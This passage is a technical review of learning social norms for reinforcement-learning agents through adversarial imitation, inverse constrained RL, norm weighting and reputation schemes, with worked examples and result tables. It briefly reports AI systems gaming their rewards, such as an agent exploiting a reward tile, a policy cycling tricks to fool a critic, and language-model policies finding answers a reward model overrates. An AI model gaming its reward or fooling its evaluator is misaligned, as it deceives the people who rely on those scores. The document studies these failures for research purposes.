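| Total training steps | 3 million | 6 million |

In both worlds he used a discount factor of 0.999, five passes over each batch of runs and a PPO clipping limit of 0.1. In Delivery he cut the discriminator's learning rate to a tenth to reduce overfitting and keep the discriminator and policy balanced. The discriminators still finished slightly ahead of the policies on both accuracy measures. He mentions regularization and compressed states as other remedies but did not use them because the agents imitated well enough without them.

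That is a reasonable decision for someone who wants only the imitating policy. For a norm model that must later guide a new agent, the discriminator's quality matters more than the policy's. The thesis had found memorisation at 50 demonstrations, yet the warehouse experiment in the *MORAL* paper by Peschl and colleagues used 50, and the abstract used ten. The thesis's experiment supports using at least 500 in this small world, but gives little evidence about how many a larger one would need.

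Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, automatically tuned a range of imitation methods in a common set-up. They recommended considering non-adversarial methods first, partly because adversarial training is unstable. To teach norms, a non-adversarial method would also have to produce a reward that the designer can add to the task reward.

### Whose behaviour to record

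The experiments use programs in place of the human demonstrators mentioned in the abstract. Programs can supply thousands of runs, and the experimenter knows what reward they followed and can compare the learned reward with it. They also make the test easier than it would be with people, whom the policy might not be able to copy perfectly and who might not be following a numerical reward. In Peschl's experiment, the demonstrator had the same network architecture as the policy that imitated it, so a perfect copy was possible, and it followed a numerical reward, so there was a reward to find.

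Peschl's caveat about simulated locomotion refers to *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021). Recordings of people also include details irrelevant to the norm. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) found that discriminators rely on such details in camera images. A cautious researcher would develop the method on synthetic runs, then repeat the experiment with human runs before trusting the number of demonstrations or the learning rates.

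The designer also has to record who gave each demonstration, because the separate norm models of Peschl and colleagues depend on those labels. Suppose they pooled two groups of equal size, one that never steps on a vase and one that does so half the time when a vase is in the way. The pooled demonstrators would step on it a quarter of the time, so once the agent imitates them, the move scores log 0.25 = −1.39. Modelled separately, the careless group would give the move −0.69 and the careful group would give it the lowest score the network can produce. Pooling therefore nearly erases a prohibition that only one group follows. Peschl and colleagues acknowledge that separate models may be infeasible for large collections of real recordings, and they suggest future research on finding the different patterns of behaviour without labels.

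The formula for f determines what the recordings should cover. They should include situations where the norm matters and could be broken, because otherwise the discriminator has nothing to contrast. They should also include plenty of permitted behaviour, especially in the places where the agent will do its job. A few recordings of people who use the extinguisher and still leave it to fetch a worker would teach the norm model that standing there is allowed, which a hundred more recordings of pure rescue would not do.

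### Learning from expert answers in language models

Since 2025, researchers have used the same contest to train language models on tasks where no program can check the answer. In *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025), the demonstrations are expert answers to questions, without the reasoning behind them. The same language model serves as the policy, which reasons and writes an answer, and as the critic, which judges which answers came from the expert. The paper starts from a model closely related to AIRL's maximum-entropy model and derives the same rule for the reward, which is to raise it on expert answers and lower it on the policy's own.

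A critic that judged one answer at a time proved unstable. As the policy's answers approached the expert's, the critic's verdicts became random, which made the reward noisy. Cai and colleagues therefore give the critic both answers to the same question and have it pick the expert's or declare a tie. The policy earns 1 point if the critic picks the policy's answer, the critic earns 1 point if it picks the expert's, and each earns a fraction of a point for a tie. Nobody appears to have tried this comparison in the warehouse, but it would address part of the memorisation problem. If the demonstration and the agent's run started from the same arrangement of workers, the critic could no longer distinguish them by that arrangement alone.

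They tested the method on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The smallest model solved 54.4% of arithmetic puzzles that involve combining four numbers to make 24, compared with 40.7% after ordinary training on the expert answers and 57.7% after reinforcement learning with a program that checks each answer. The method trailed training with a checker by more on general mathematics problems, where the largest model scored 57.5%, against 49.3% for the best other method without a checker and 66.2% with one. Poetry has no checker, so GPT-5 acted as judge, and it rated the largest model's poem above the human poet's in 25% of cases, compared with 5.9% after ordinary training on the poems. The datasets were far larger than Peschl's, at about 131,000 puzzles, 103,000 mathematics problems and 40,000 poems, and GPT-5 had written the "expert" answers to the puzzles.

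The critic also helped after training. When the smallest model wrote 16 answers to each mathematics problem and the critic chose between them in a knockout tournament, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 53.6%.

Cai and colleagues made training work partly by storing all of the policy's past answers, a method relevant to norm models of any size. They noticed that the policy cycled through a fixed set of tricks that fooled the critic, returning to old ones after the critic had forgotten them, so they now draw half of the critic's examples from this store. Without it, accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, the largest drop from removing any single component. Peschl trained his discriminator only on runs from the current policy, enlarging the batches instead of keeping old runs, so it could have forgotten earlier violations in the same way.

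Other work differs mainly in what it requires from the expert. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapts AIRL to written reasoning and learns from the expert's steps as well as the final answer. Its reward can apply to a whole solution, to intervals or to every step, and the designer can reuse it to rank answers or find the step where a solution goes wrong. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) describes AIRL-S, which keeps only reasoning that leads to a correct answer and adds a reward for correctness. Designers teaching an unwritten norm can't filter demonstrations this way because they have no answer key.

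Cai and colleagues show that adversarial rewards can work well beyond grid worlds, but their method imitates good answers, which is easier to check than following a norm while pursuing another goal. On the arithmetic puzzle, their method needed more training than one that used a checker, and on poetry the rewards of the policy and critic oscillated. They could not extract a stable, readable standard from the critic, which may favour very different answers at different points in training. A designer who wanted to freeze such a critic and use it as a norm model would have to choose which version to keep.

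## Using an agent that looks for violations

In AIRL the policy breaks norms mainly by accident, before it has learned to imitate the demonstrators. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning gives the agent a reason to break them, because the designer supplies a task reward and trains the agent to earn as much of it as the current norm model permits. If the agent then does something that demonstrators avoid, training updates the norm model to forbid that behaviour, and the agent has to find another way to earn reward. These steps repeat until the agent no longer finds rewarding behaviour that demonstrators avoid.

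When the agent looks for violations, the absence of a move is strong evidence of a norm only if somebody would have gained by making it. AIRL, by contrast, penalizes any move that only the agent makes, whether or not anybody would have gained by it. If the shortest way to the door leads over a vase and everybody walks around it, there is probably a norm about vases. People don't walk in circles either, but that need not reflect a norm, because they have nothing to gain from it.

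### Inferring a norm from forgone reward

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave this reasoning a formula. They use the same maximum-entropy model of demonstrators as AIRL, but they treat the reward R as known and look for an unknown set C of forbidden moves. A run that contains a forbidden move has probability zero. In a world without chance events, every other run has the probability

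P(run) = exp(R(run)) / Z(C)

where Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all permitted runs. Each added prohibition makes Z(C) smaller and the remaining runs more probable. The most likely C therefore rules out as much as possible of what an unconstrained agent would do, without ruling out anything that a demonstrator did. If C rules out a share q of the unconstrained agent's runs, then N demonstrations that all respect C become 1/(1 − q)ᴺ times as likely.

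A room of three by three squares has a vase on the centre square. A robot starts in the middle of the left side, has to reach the middle of the right side, and loses a point per step. The straight route over the vase takes two steps, and the detours along the top and bottom rows take four each. If these are the only routes, the formula predicts that an unconstrained agent goes over the vase in 79% of runs and takes each detour in about 11%. If ten people all walk along the top, a ban on the centre square makes their recordings about five million times as likely as they would be with no ban, whereas a ban on the bottom row makes them only three times as likely. Banning a move that the unconstrained agent would make in 1% of runs makes the recordings only 1.1 times as likely, so they are very weak evidence for that ban.

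Scobee and Sastry's program adds one prohibition at a time, on a single state, action or feature of the environment. It always picks the prohibition that rules out the most predicted behaviour, and it stops when the next one would bring predicted and recorded behaviour closer by less than a set threshold. They restrict the search because the best answer would otherwise always be to forbid every move missing from the recordings.

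The first test used a nine-by-nine grid and 100 synthetic demonstrations. The program found prohibitions that agreed with the true ones, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The agent was travelling from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, so it would rarely have made that move even if it were allowed. The omission would matter only if the agent were sent in the opposite direction. In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The program had learned its reward from people crossing the same floor when it was empty. It detected the obstacle but also wrongly marked three free squares.

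The method needs demonstrations in which people do the agent's job, or another job with a known reward. In the recordings described in Peschl's abstract, people mostly neglected the profitable goal tile, so the method would probably infer that the norm is to keep off that tile. The demonstrators should instead fetch the workers first and then go to the tile. The profitable behavior they avoid would then be standing on the tile while somebody is still lost, and forbidding that comes close to a duty to rescue. Wu and Lin's complaint that such recordings are expensive applies here too.

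Scobee and Sastry also require every demonstration to follow the norm. A single recording of somebody stepping on the vase would stop their method from inferring a ban on the centre square, however many other people walked around the vase.

### Replacing the list with a network

A program cannot check every state and action when a robot's position and joint angles vary continuously. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, therefore train a neural network ζ(s, a) that outputs a number close to 1 for permitted moves and close to 0 for forbidden ones. The score of a whole run, ζ(run), is the product of its moves' scores, so one forbidden move brings it close to 0.

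Each round begins with the policy, which solves

maximize J(π) + entropy bonus, subject to E[1 − ζ(run)] ≤ α

where α is a very small number and the bonus rewards varied behaviour. An algorithm enforces the limit by subtracting a penalty of μ times the excess. It raises the multiplier μ while the policy is over the limit and lowers it again when the policy is under. Then the network changes in the direction

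E_demonstrations[∇ log ζ(run)] − E_agent[∇ log ζ(run)]

which raises ζ on what demonstrators do and lowers it on what the agent does. This resembles AIRL's update, but the agent's runs now come from a policy that was chasing the task reward. A further term pulls ζ towards 1 everywhere, so that the network forbids as little as it can while still explaining the demonstrations. Because retraining the policy takes a long time, Anwar and colleagues update the network several times on the same runs, reweighting them as ζ changes, and stop once the policy that ζ implies has drifted too far from the one that produced the runs.

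One of their tests uses a grid world called LapGridWorld, where an agent should drive clockwise around a track and earns 3 points whenever it moves onto a tile marked with a golden dollar. An agent trained on this reward alone exploits it by stepping back and forth on one such tile. The other tests use the simulated robots Half-Cheetah and Ant, which can walk backwards more easily than forwards. The experimenters forbid the area behind the line x = −3 and end a run as soon as a robot crosses it.

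They compared their method with two simpler ones. The first trains a classifier to separate the demonstrations from the runs of an unconstrained agent, and uses that classifier in place of ζ. This method did much worse. The second adds log ζ to the task reward and trains ζ as the discriminator in GAIL, without a limit or a multiplier. This method did as well as the full one, and both reached the expert's level.

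The methods differed when Anwar and colleagues transferred the constraints learned with Ant to two other robots, a simple point-shaped robot that earns its reward by circling and an Ant with two disabled legs. Only agents trained with the full method's constraint performed as well as an expert. Agents trained with either of the simpler methods' constraints never crossed the line, but they earned less than an agent that ignored the constraint, so their constraints evidently forbade far more than crossing the line. This suggests caution about reusing a norm model like the one in Peschl's abstract, which adds a discriminator's score to the task reward, because the GAIL variant is the closest of the three methods to it. Counting violations alone would not have revealed the problem, since a robot that hardly moves doesn't commit any.

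### Why several tasks narrow the prohibitions

The room with the vase shows how over-broad prohibitions arise. Once the centre square is off limits, the agent divides its runs evenly between the top and bottom rows, while all ten people still walk along the top. Banning the bottom row makes the recordings 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely and reduces the gap between predicted and recorded behaviour by log 2 ≈ 0.69, well over the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used. The program would therefore forbid the bottom row, although nothing stands there. The formula treats ten people's choices between equally long routes as ten independent coin tosses, but people may all keep to one side out of habit.

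In a second task, the robot has to get from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. People doing this task walk straight along the bottom row, so these recordings rule out a ban on that row. The ban on the centre square remains, because nobody crosses that square in either task.

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) introduced the problem of learning a constraint that several tasks share. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, made it a game that works with deep networks. Their example is a kitchen robot that should not break plates, whether it is making toast or cleaning the dishes. For tasks k = 1 to K, with known rewards rₖ and expert policies πEₖ, the game is

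max over c and μₖ ≥ 0, min over πₖ, of Σₖ [J(πEₖ, rₖ − μₖc) − J(πₖ, rₖ − μₖc)]

where J(π, x) is the average total of x over a run. Each task has its own policy and its own multiplier μₖ, but there is only one cost function c. The policies earn as much as they can within the limit on c. The program then picks a new c that charges the policies as much as possible relative to the experts. It counts the policies from all earlier rounds, so an old violation does not drop out of the data, which is the purpose that Cai and colleagues' store of past answers serves in language models. Kim and colleagues allow only constraints that every expert satisfies, and this condition is what clears the bottom row in the example.

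In the single-task version, the method guarantees that at least one round produces a constraint under which the new policy earns at least as much reward as the expert and breaks the true rule only slightly more often. This difference shrinks with more rounds. With several tasks, a similar guarantee holds on average for new tasks of the same kind, if the designer has sampled enough tasks. The method is not guaranteed to find the true constraint, which would require as many suitably different experts as there are pairs of state and action, or 324 for a bare six-by-six grid with nine actions.

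Their single-task experiments used Ant, with either a speed limit or a slanted boundary that it must not cross. Experts trained on the true rule supplied 20 runs. For comparison, Kim and colleagues adapted the method of *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, which estimates the constraint once, from higher-reward runs that the expert could have made. The table shows total reward and violations per run, relative to the expert's and averaged over three random seeds.

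| Rule and method | Error in learned rule | Reward vs expert | Violations vs expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary: Kim and colleagues, round 1 | 0.052 | −569 | −270 |
| Boundary: Kim and colleagues, round 10 | 0.000 | +72 | −134 |
| Boundary: earlier method | 0.311 | −385 | +1,958 |
| Speed: Kim and colleagues, round 1 | 0.249 | −12 | +244 |
| Speed: Kim and colleagues, round 10 | 0.006 | +47 | +22 |
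| Speed: earlier method | 0.246 | +28 | +135 |

Since both methods fit the constraint in the same way, the comparison mostly measures what repetition adds. After one round, the agent was too cautious about the boundary and too fast for the speed limit, and ten rounds largely corrected both faults. However, the constraint in these experiments was a linear function of the ant's position or speed alone, so the experimenters had given the learner considerable help by telling it which quantity mattered, as Noothigattu and colleagues had in Pac-Man. The experts did not need to perform well, though. When Kim and colleagues added random noise to every action of the expert, the learned rule was no longer exact, but the agent still outperformed the expert and was just as safe.

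The maze experiment is a harder test. Ant can walk through the walls, but every step inside one breaks the rule. Each of the ten tasks has a different goal on the right-hand side of the maze. A deep network trained on one task inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten networks separately and taking the average or maximum of their outputs also failed, probably because the other nine experts never visit a corridor that one expert needs. One network trained on all ten tasks recovered the walls approximately, and the agents matched the experts in both reward and violations.

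### The dispute over whether the limit is needed

These methods nest three optimizations: one for the policy, one for the multiplier and one for the constraint. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the multiplier is superfluous. Its job is to scale the cost until the agent obeys. If the program is learning the cost anyway, it can learn a cost that already has the right size, and the game becomes

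max over c, min over π, of J(πE, r − c) − J(π, r − c)

which is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with a known task reward added. They prove that the two games have the same value whenever any positive multiple of an allowed cost function is also allowed. A network with an unbounded output meets this condition, but one confined to values between 0 and 1, like ζ, does not.

Their experiments covered five simulated robots, mostly with limits on position. They measured the share of runs with at least one violation and the reward collected before the first one. The plain version had a lower violation rate than an existing implementation of Anwar and colleagues' method, and the difference was statistically significant on three of four summary statistics. It also collected about as much reward or more. An improved version did significantly better on all four reward statistics and three of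 the four violation statistics. The most useful change was a penalty on any cost the network assigns to the expert's own moves. When the experimenters made 20%, 50% or 80% of the Half-Cheetah demonstrations unsafe, both methods still kept violations close to zero.

Part of this advantage may come from the underlying learning algorithms, which differed between the two methods. Hugessen and colleagues also report large differences between random seeds and don't claim that the simpler method is always better. Their version removes the multiplier but still gives the agent the task reward throughout, so the agent still has a reason to look for profitable violations. Their results therefore don't vindicate AIRL in the form Peschl used for his thesis, where the policy trains on the discriminator's reward alone.

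In reply, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the simpler method needs less data, but that its learned penalty may not keep an agent safe in a new environment, a problem that transferring a constraint largely avoids. In the room with the vase, a penalty of 3 points outweighs the two steps saved by crossing the centre, but it would not outweigh five steps saved in a larger room. With a limit, the multiplier would rise until the robot stopped crossing the centre.

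*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) had already shown that a single penalty shared between tasks can be impossible to find, even when the task rewards are known. A huge penalty works for every task if the rule allows no exceptions, but if it allows a few, a penalty that keeps one task within the limit may prevent every exception in another. Kim and colleagues point out that this result does not apply to their game, because each task has its own multiplier.

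Hugessen and colleagues say that a designer can take the cost learned by their simpler method, impose it as a limit in a new task and fit a new multiplier there, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. For a robot that will keep its present job, the evidence favours the simpler method. A designer who expects to reuse the norm should carry over the cost function but refit its scale for each new task.

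Even a correctly scaled constraint may not transfer to a different agent. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that these methods tend to learn the set of states from which a violation is unavoidable, which is larger than the set where the violation occurs. A driver who wants to avoid a tree also avoids being two metres from it at full speed. The best policy is the same whether the rule forbids hitting the tree or forbids every state that inevitably leads to hitting it, so demonstrations cannot distinguish the two. The learned rule is useful for the original car because it takes effect while a crash can still be avoided. But the region it forbids depends on the car's brakes, so the rule takes effect too late for a heavier vehicle and forbids safe driving in a more agile one. The successful transfers by Anwar and colleagues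 involved a fixed line and slow robots, which is probably an easy case.

### The same adversary for language models

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that has learned from people's judgements to score answers. The reward model plays the same role as the norm model, and a policy trained on its scores for long enough tends to find answers that it overrates. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) deliberately trains a policy to find such answers, then uses them to train the reward model.

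In the robot experiments, the task reward determined which actions scored well, and the demonstrations determined which ones people avoid. The language-model version has the reward model's score, but no demonstrations that show which high-scoring answers are bad. Because a high-scoring answer may simply be good, the adversary needs a second judge to identify the faulty ones.

One possible judge is another reward model. If the adversary earns the difference between the two models' scores, it gets 6 points for an answer that the model under attack scores at 9 and the second model scores at 3. But if both models learned from comparisons in which people tended to prefer longer answers, both might give a padded, empty answer 9 points, and the adversary would earn nothing for producing it. Retraining would therefore make the model under attack more robust only to faults that the second model does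 not share. It could also make the model worse, because when the second model is the one that is wrong, a good answer may enter the training data as a bad example.

The adversary may find only the faults that its own reward makes visible, and nothing inside this loop prevents that, so the safeguards have to come from outside. People can read a random sample of the highest-scoring answers, including those on which the judges agree, and developers can hold out a set of known faults when building the adversary and use them to test it. If scores keep rising during later training while human ratings stay flat, the adversary has missed something. Adversaries for robots have the same weakness, because they break a norm only where one of the supplied task rewards makes it worth breaking.

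## Weighing the norm against the task

How far an agent keeps a learned norm depends on the norm weight λ. In Peschl's abstract, λ enters the training loop of AIRL itself. The discriminator keeps learning to tell demonstrations from the agent's moves, and between its updates the policy maximizes

E[Σ λ(f(s, a) − log π(a|s)) + (1 − λ)r₀(s, a)]

where r₀ is the task reward and the sum covers the steps of a run. With λ = 1 this is ordinary AIRL, and with λ = 0 the agent pursues only its task.

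### A penalty for straying from the demonstrators

Peschl reads this objective as the task reward minus a penalty. Under the maximum-entropy model, f predicts how probable each run is for a demonstrator. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's runs and that prediction is

KL = E[Σ (log π − f)] + log Z

where Z makes the predicted probabilities add up to one. The environment's own chance events affect both distributions equally and cancel out. Substituting this into the objective and dividing by 1 − λ gives

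J(π) − (λ/(1 − λ)) · KL + a constant

where J(π) is the average task return. The penalty's multiplier is 0.11 at λ = 0.1, 1 at λ = 0.5 and 4 at λ = 0.8. The agent may depart from demonstrated behaviour wherever the task reward pays for the departure. This reading treats f as fixed, whereas in the loop every discriminator update changes the prediction that the agent has to stay close to.

An invented example, which does not come from Peschl's work, shows what the penalty permits. An agent makes a single choice between helping somebody, going to its goal, and taking a shortcut that breaks a norm. Demonstrators help 90% of the time, go to the goal 9% of the time and take the shortcut 1% of the time. The task rewards are 0, 1 and 1.5. With only one state, the best f is log πE, the logarithm of the demonstrators' own probabilities, whatever the agent does. The policy that maximizes the objective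 is then

π(a) ∝ πE(a) · exp((1 − λ)r₀(a)/λ)

so the agent starts from the demonstrators' habits and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with its task reward.

| Norm weight λ | Helps | Goes to the goal | Takes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.8 | 87% | 11% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 21% | 4% |
| 0.3 | 42% | 43% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 9% | 91% |

At λ = 0.1, the agent usually commits a violation that demonstrators commit once in a hundred choices. The norm model is correct, since f is exactly what AIRL should learn. But the violation scores half a point more than the legitimate goal, and the exponential turns that difference into a factor of 90.

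Better-behaved demonstrators offer only limited protection. If they take the shortcut ten times less often, it becomes as attractive as before once its reward rises by λ · log 10/(1 − λ). That is 0.26 points at λ = 0.1 and 9.2 points at λ = 0.8. Even a shortcut that they never take keeps some probability, because a real network never gives it a score of minus infinity. A designer who worries about a particular violation should therefore estimate the largest reward it could bring before choosing λ.

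### One loop or two steps

In the thesis's two-step version, Peschl freezes f after AIRL finishes, then trains a policy on (1 − λ)r₀ + λf for each weight λ he tries.

He describes the single loop as more sample-efficient, meaning it needs fewer environment steps. It also lets the discriminator learn from an agent that is pursuing the task reward. However, the designer has to choose λ before there is a norm model to examine, and every new λ requires a new norm model. The single loop also runs a greater risk that f will penalize the agent for doing its job.

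With two steps, the designer trains f once and can test or rescale it before combining it with any task. Peschl also regards the separation as a safety mechanism, because whoever sets the weights later can only change the priorities among existing rewards. The drawback is that the discriminator no longer updates f, so if the new policy reaches states where f is wrong, the error remains. Peschl found it difficult to train new policies on AIRL rewards in discrete worlds, and took this as a sign that the reward network had overfitted to the policy it was trained against.

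The two versions also treat randomness differently. In the single loop, the term −log π has the weight λ, and the formula for the one-choice example depends on this. Peschl carries the penalty reading over to the two-step version, but there his settings give the entropy bonus a fixed weight of 0.05. The solution for a single choice becomes

π(a) ∝ πE(a)^(λ/0.05) · exp((1 − λ)r₀(a)/0.05)

At λ = 0.8 this raises the demonstrators' probabilities to the sixteenth power, which removes almost all of their variety. The agent nearly always takes the option with the highest weighted score, which is helping if λ is above about 0.30, the goal if it is between 0.19 and 0.30, and the shortcut if it is below 0.19. The shortcut's share is 0.1% at λ = 0.3, down from 15% with the single loop, but 99% at λ = 0.1, up from 91%. An agent trained in two steps may therefore look reliable at one weight and break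 the norm almost every time at a slightly lower one.

### What the warehouse experiments found

For the abstract, Peschl trained agents with the single loop at several values of λ, for one million steps each (10,000 runs of 100 steps). The ten human demonstrations mostly neglected the goal tile, so the agent had to learn to spend time there from the task reward. At λ = 0.1, it both picked up workers and spent time on the tile.

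Peschl calls the results preliminary but claims in the abstract that the agent's performance on its goal remains optimal, given that it respects the norm. Peschl reports neither how many workers the agent saved nor how the best possible goal time was determined. The error bars cover 100 test runs, so they show variation between runs, not how much the result would change if the agent were retrained. Repeating the training would have been the more important check, because rewards learned from so few demonstrations vary considerably between random seeds.

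The warehouse also gives the agent little incentive to break the norm. The one rewarded way to break it is to stand on the tile while people are still lost, and no forbidden action yields more reward than the task itself. The success at λ = 0.1 therefore doesn't show what the agent would do if it could get more reward by, say, pushing a worker out of its way.

The thesis covers the two-step version in more detail. Peschl trained a policy for six million steps at each weight, twice as long as he trained the norm model. His λ is the weight of the task, so the table converts his figures to norm weights. The middle column is λ/(1 − λ), where λ is the converted norm weight, and shows how much task reward one point of norm score is worth to the agent.

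| Norm weight λ | Task points per point of norm score | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 5.7 | spends much less time at the extinguisher |
| 0.80 | 4.0 | saves everybody and uses the rest of its time for the extinguisher |
| 0.75 | 3.0 | no longer saves every worker |

Peschl and colleagues repeat the sweep in *MORAL* but leave out the lowest norm weights because they all lead to the same trivial policy, presumably going straight to the extinguisher and staying there.

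The result at a norm weight of 0.85 is puzzling if f contains only the rescue norm. Once the robot has saved everybody, only task reward is left to collect, so any positive task weight should send it to the extinguisher. One explanation is that f also penalizes standing there, because the demonstrator wandered at random after its rescues. Another is that the task reward became too small to learn from. At this weight, a step on the tile is worth only 0.015 points, which the entropy bonus or small errors in f could easily outweigh. Plotting f for a robot that stands on the tile after everybody has left would help distinguish these explanations and show whether f had learned something besides the norm.

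The norm weight is 0.1 in the abstract and 0.8 in the thesis, where it appears as 0.2 before conversion. A point of norm score therefore counts 36 times as much, relative to the task reward, in the thesis. This doesn't show that the thesis's agent gave people higher priority, because f has a different scale in each version (the demonstrations came from humans in one and a program in the other) and the −log π term is weighted differently. In the abstract, the workers also move around and the robot has more time to reach them.

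The abstract does not give the tile's reward, and this alone could account for a large difference. Suppose demonstrators spend 1% of their time on the tile. If we apply the single-loop formula to shares of time, ignoring the walking in between, then at λ = 0.1 a reward of 0.1 per step, as in the thesis, would keep the agent on the tile for about 2% of its time, and a reward of 1 per step for about 99%. A published norm weight is therefore useless without the task reward and norm model used with it.

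### Why a learned reward has no natural scale

The warehouse sweep also shows that λ must be set within a narrow range. Between 0.75 and 0.85, the value of a point of norm score relative to task reward less than doubles, yet the agent goes from abandoning workers to neglecting its job. If a second round of AIRL produced an f twice as large, keeping λ at 0.80 would double the norm's influence and overshoot this range. The designer would have to lower λ to 0.67 to restore the old behaviour.

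According to the thesis, the scores of a learned reward are meaningful only relative to one another, so a score of 3 on its own could be high or low. Doubling every score leaves the Pareto-optimal policies unchanged but changes the λ that produces each one.

In theory, AIRL fixes the units of f, but those units depend on how consistently people act. Suppose a second group of demonstrators has the same norm as the group in the one-choice example but follows it more carefully, helping 99% of the time, going to the goal 0.9% of the time and taking the shortcut 0.1% of the time. The gap between the scores for helping and for taking the shortcut is 4.5 points for the first group and 6.9 for the second. Memorisation by the discriminator distorts the scale further.

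Peschl used the raw f in his sweep but later divided each learned reward by the size of the return that the imitation policy earns on it:

f̄(s, a) = f(s, a)/|J_f(π*)|

Here π* is the policy that AIRL trained alongside f, and J_f(π*) is its average return when f is the reward. Calculating this return takes almost no extra compute because π* is already available. Normalizing gives each norm model's π* a return of 1 or −1 under that model, which makes several norm models easier to combine. It also matters when the weights are learned from people's comparisons, as in *MORAL*. Peschl and colleagues point out that with a very large reward, a single answer could rule out most of the possible weights.

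The task reward is not rescaled. In the thesis's warehouse, a robot that stood at the extinguisher for a whole run would collect 7.5 points, while perfect imitation of the demonstrators counts as 1 point at most, so setting λ to 0.5 still does not make the norm and the task equally important.

Dividing by the return has a less obvious flaw, which is that it can inflate the norm of very consistent demonstrators. If f equals log πE, the imitation policy's return is the average of log πE over the demonstrators' choices. This is minus their entropy, which is close to zero when they are very consistent. In the example, the divisors are 0.36 for the first group and 0.06 for the careful group. Dividing by them increases the gap between helping and the shortcut from 4.5 to about 13 points for the first group and from 6.9 to about 116 for the careful group. The careful group's gap is 1.5 times as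 large as the first group's before normalisation and nine times as large afterwards.

Peschl found that the normalisation worked well enough in his experiments. His demonstrators were programs trained by the same algorithm, so they probably did not differ much in consistency. With human demonstrators, it would be safer to divide by the difference between the imitation policy's return and that of a policy that acts at random. Taking the difference also cancels any constant that training has added to every score, provided all runs have the same length. In the example, the two gaps would be 2.2 and 1.8.

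### A weight that follows the agent's record

*HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed penalty that λ sets for a violation with a reputation w between 0 and 1. This reputation falls when the agent breaks a norm, recovers slowly while the agent complies, and scales down the task reward in the meantime. HAVA is short for "Hybrid Approach to Value Alignment", because the method combines written rules with norms learned from data.

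The written rules are mandatory. If the agent chooses an action that they forbid, the program executes the closest permitted action instead. The learned norms come from a model trained on recorded behaviour, which gives the set of acceptable actions in each state, and the agent may violate them. At each step the program measures the distance d from the agent's chosen action to the nearest acceptable one and computes

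δ = max((τ − d)/τ, 0)

where τ is the distance at which a violation counts as complete. It does this for the rules and for the learned norms, and keeps the lower δ. The new reputation is

w′ = min(w + α(eʷ − 1) + 0.001, δ)

so a violation cuts the reputation at once, while good conduct restores it gradually. With α = 10, an agent whose reputation has fallen to 0 climbs back through 0.001, 0.012 and 0.13 to 1 in four steps. With α = 0.1 it needs 45. A positive task reward r becomes w′r, and a negative one becomes (2 − w′)r, so an agent in complete disgrace earns nothing and pays double for its costs. The reputation is part of the state, which lets the agent learn what a violation will cost it later.

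The first test is a grid of 49 squares where the agent loses a point per step and gains 100 at the goal. Under the social norm, it should keep off nine squares of lawn. Varys and colleagues calculated the discounted returns of three routes: one that violates the norm most, one that crosses less of the lawn, and one that avoids the lawn.

| α | Steps to full recovery | Worst offender | Lesser offender | Avoids the lawn |
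|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 86 | 76 | 67 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 75 | 67 |
| 2 | 7 | −5 | 73 | 67 |
| 1.2 | 9 | −8 | 27 | 67 |
| 1 | 10 | −8 | 6 | 67 |

At α = 10, the worst offender regains its reputation just before it reaches the goal and collects the full 100 points. How much a violation reduces the agent's reward therefore depends on when the agent commits it. When the reward comes only at the end, Varys and colleagues recommend a recovery time as long as a well-behaved run.

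The table also shows why α is easier to set than λ. The route that avoids the lawn returns 67 at any α, because an agent that never breaks a norm never loses reputation. A designer can lower α until that route becomes the best, and lowering it further would not change the ranking. In Peschl's warehouse, by contrast, too high a norm weight ruined the agent's work. The units of the task reward also matter less. Doubling every task reward doubles every return in the table, so the agent's choice stays the same, whereas with a weighted sum the designer would have to find a new λ.

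A lasting reputation could also encourage help that earns no task reward. In the post office, Al Nahian and colleagues' multiplying agents hardly ever gave such help. If the learned norms required the robot to pick up a worker next to it, walking past would reduce its reward at the extinguisher for many steps afterwards. Varys and colleagues did not test such a duty, and their model would first have to learn that walking past is unacceptable.

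The second test is a road junction in SUMO, a traffic simulator. The agent drives a car across it from west to east, choosing a speed at each of about 220 steps, and earns more reward the faster it goes. The written rules cover safe driving, right of way and a limit of 50 km/h. A model learns the acceptable range of speeds from simulated drivers, and a deviation of 1 km/h counts as a complete violation. The simulated drivers finished between steps 217 and 225. With α set to 10 or 0.5, the agent drove too fast and finished around step 200. With α = 0.1, it finished at step 225 on average, and its speed fell outside the acceptable range by a mean of 0.8 km/h and a median of zero.

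A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions, found no significant difference between the agent and the simulated drivers (p = 0.42). Varys and colleagues take this as proof that the two are statistically indistinguishable, but failing to detect a difference doesn't prove there is none. They had also tried three values of α and kept the one that made the agent resemble the drivers. The drivers were variants of the same traffic model that enforced the written rules, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well the method would imitate people.

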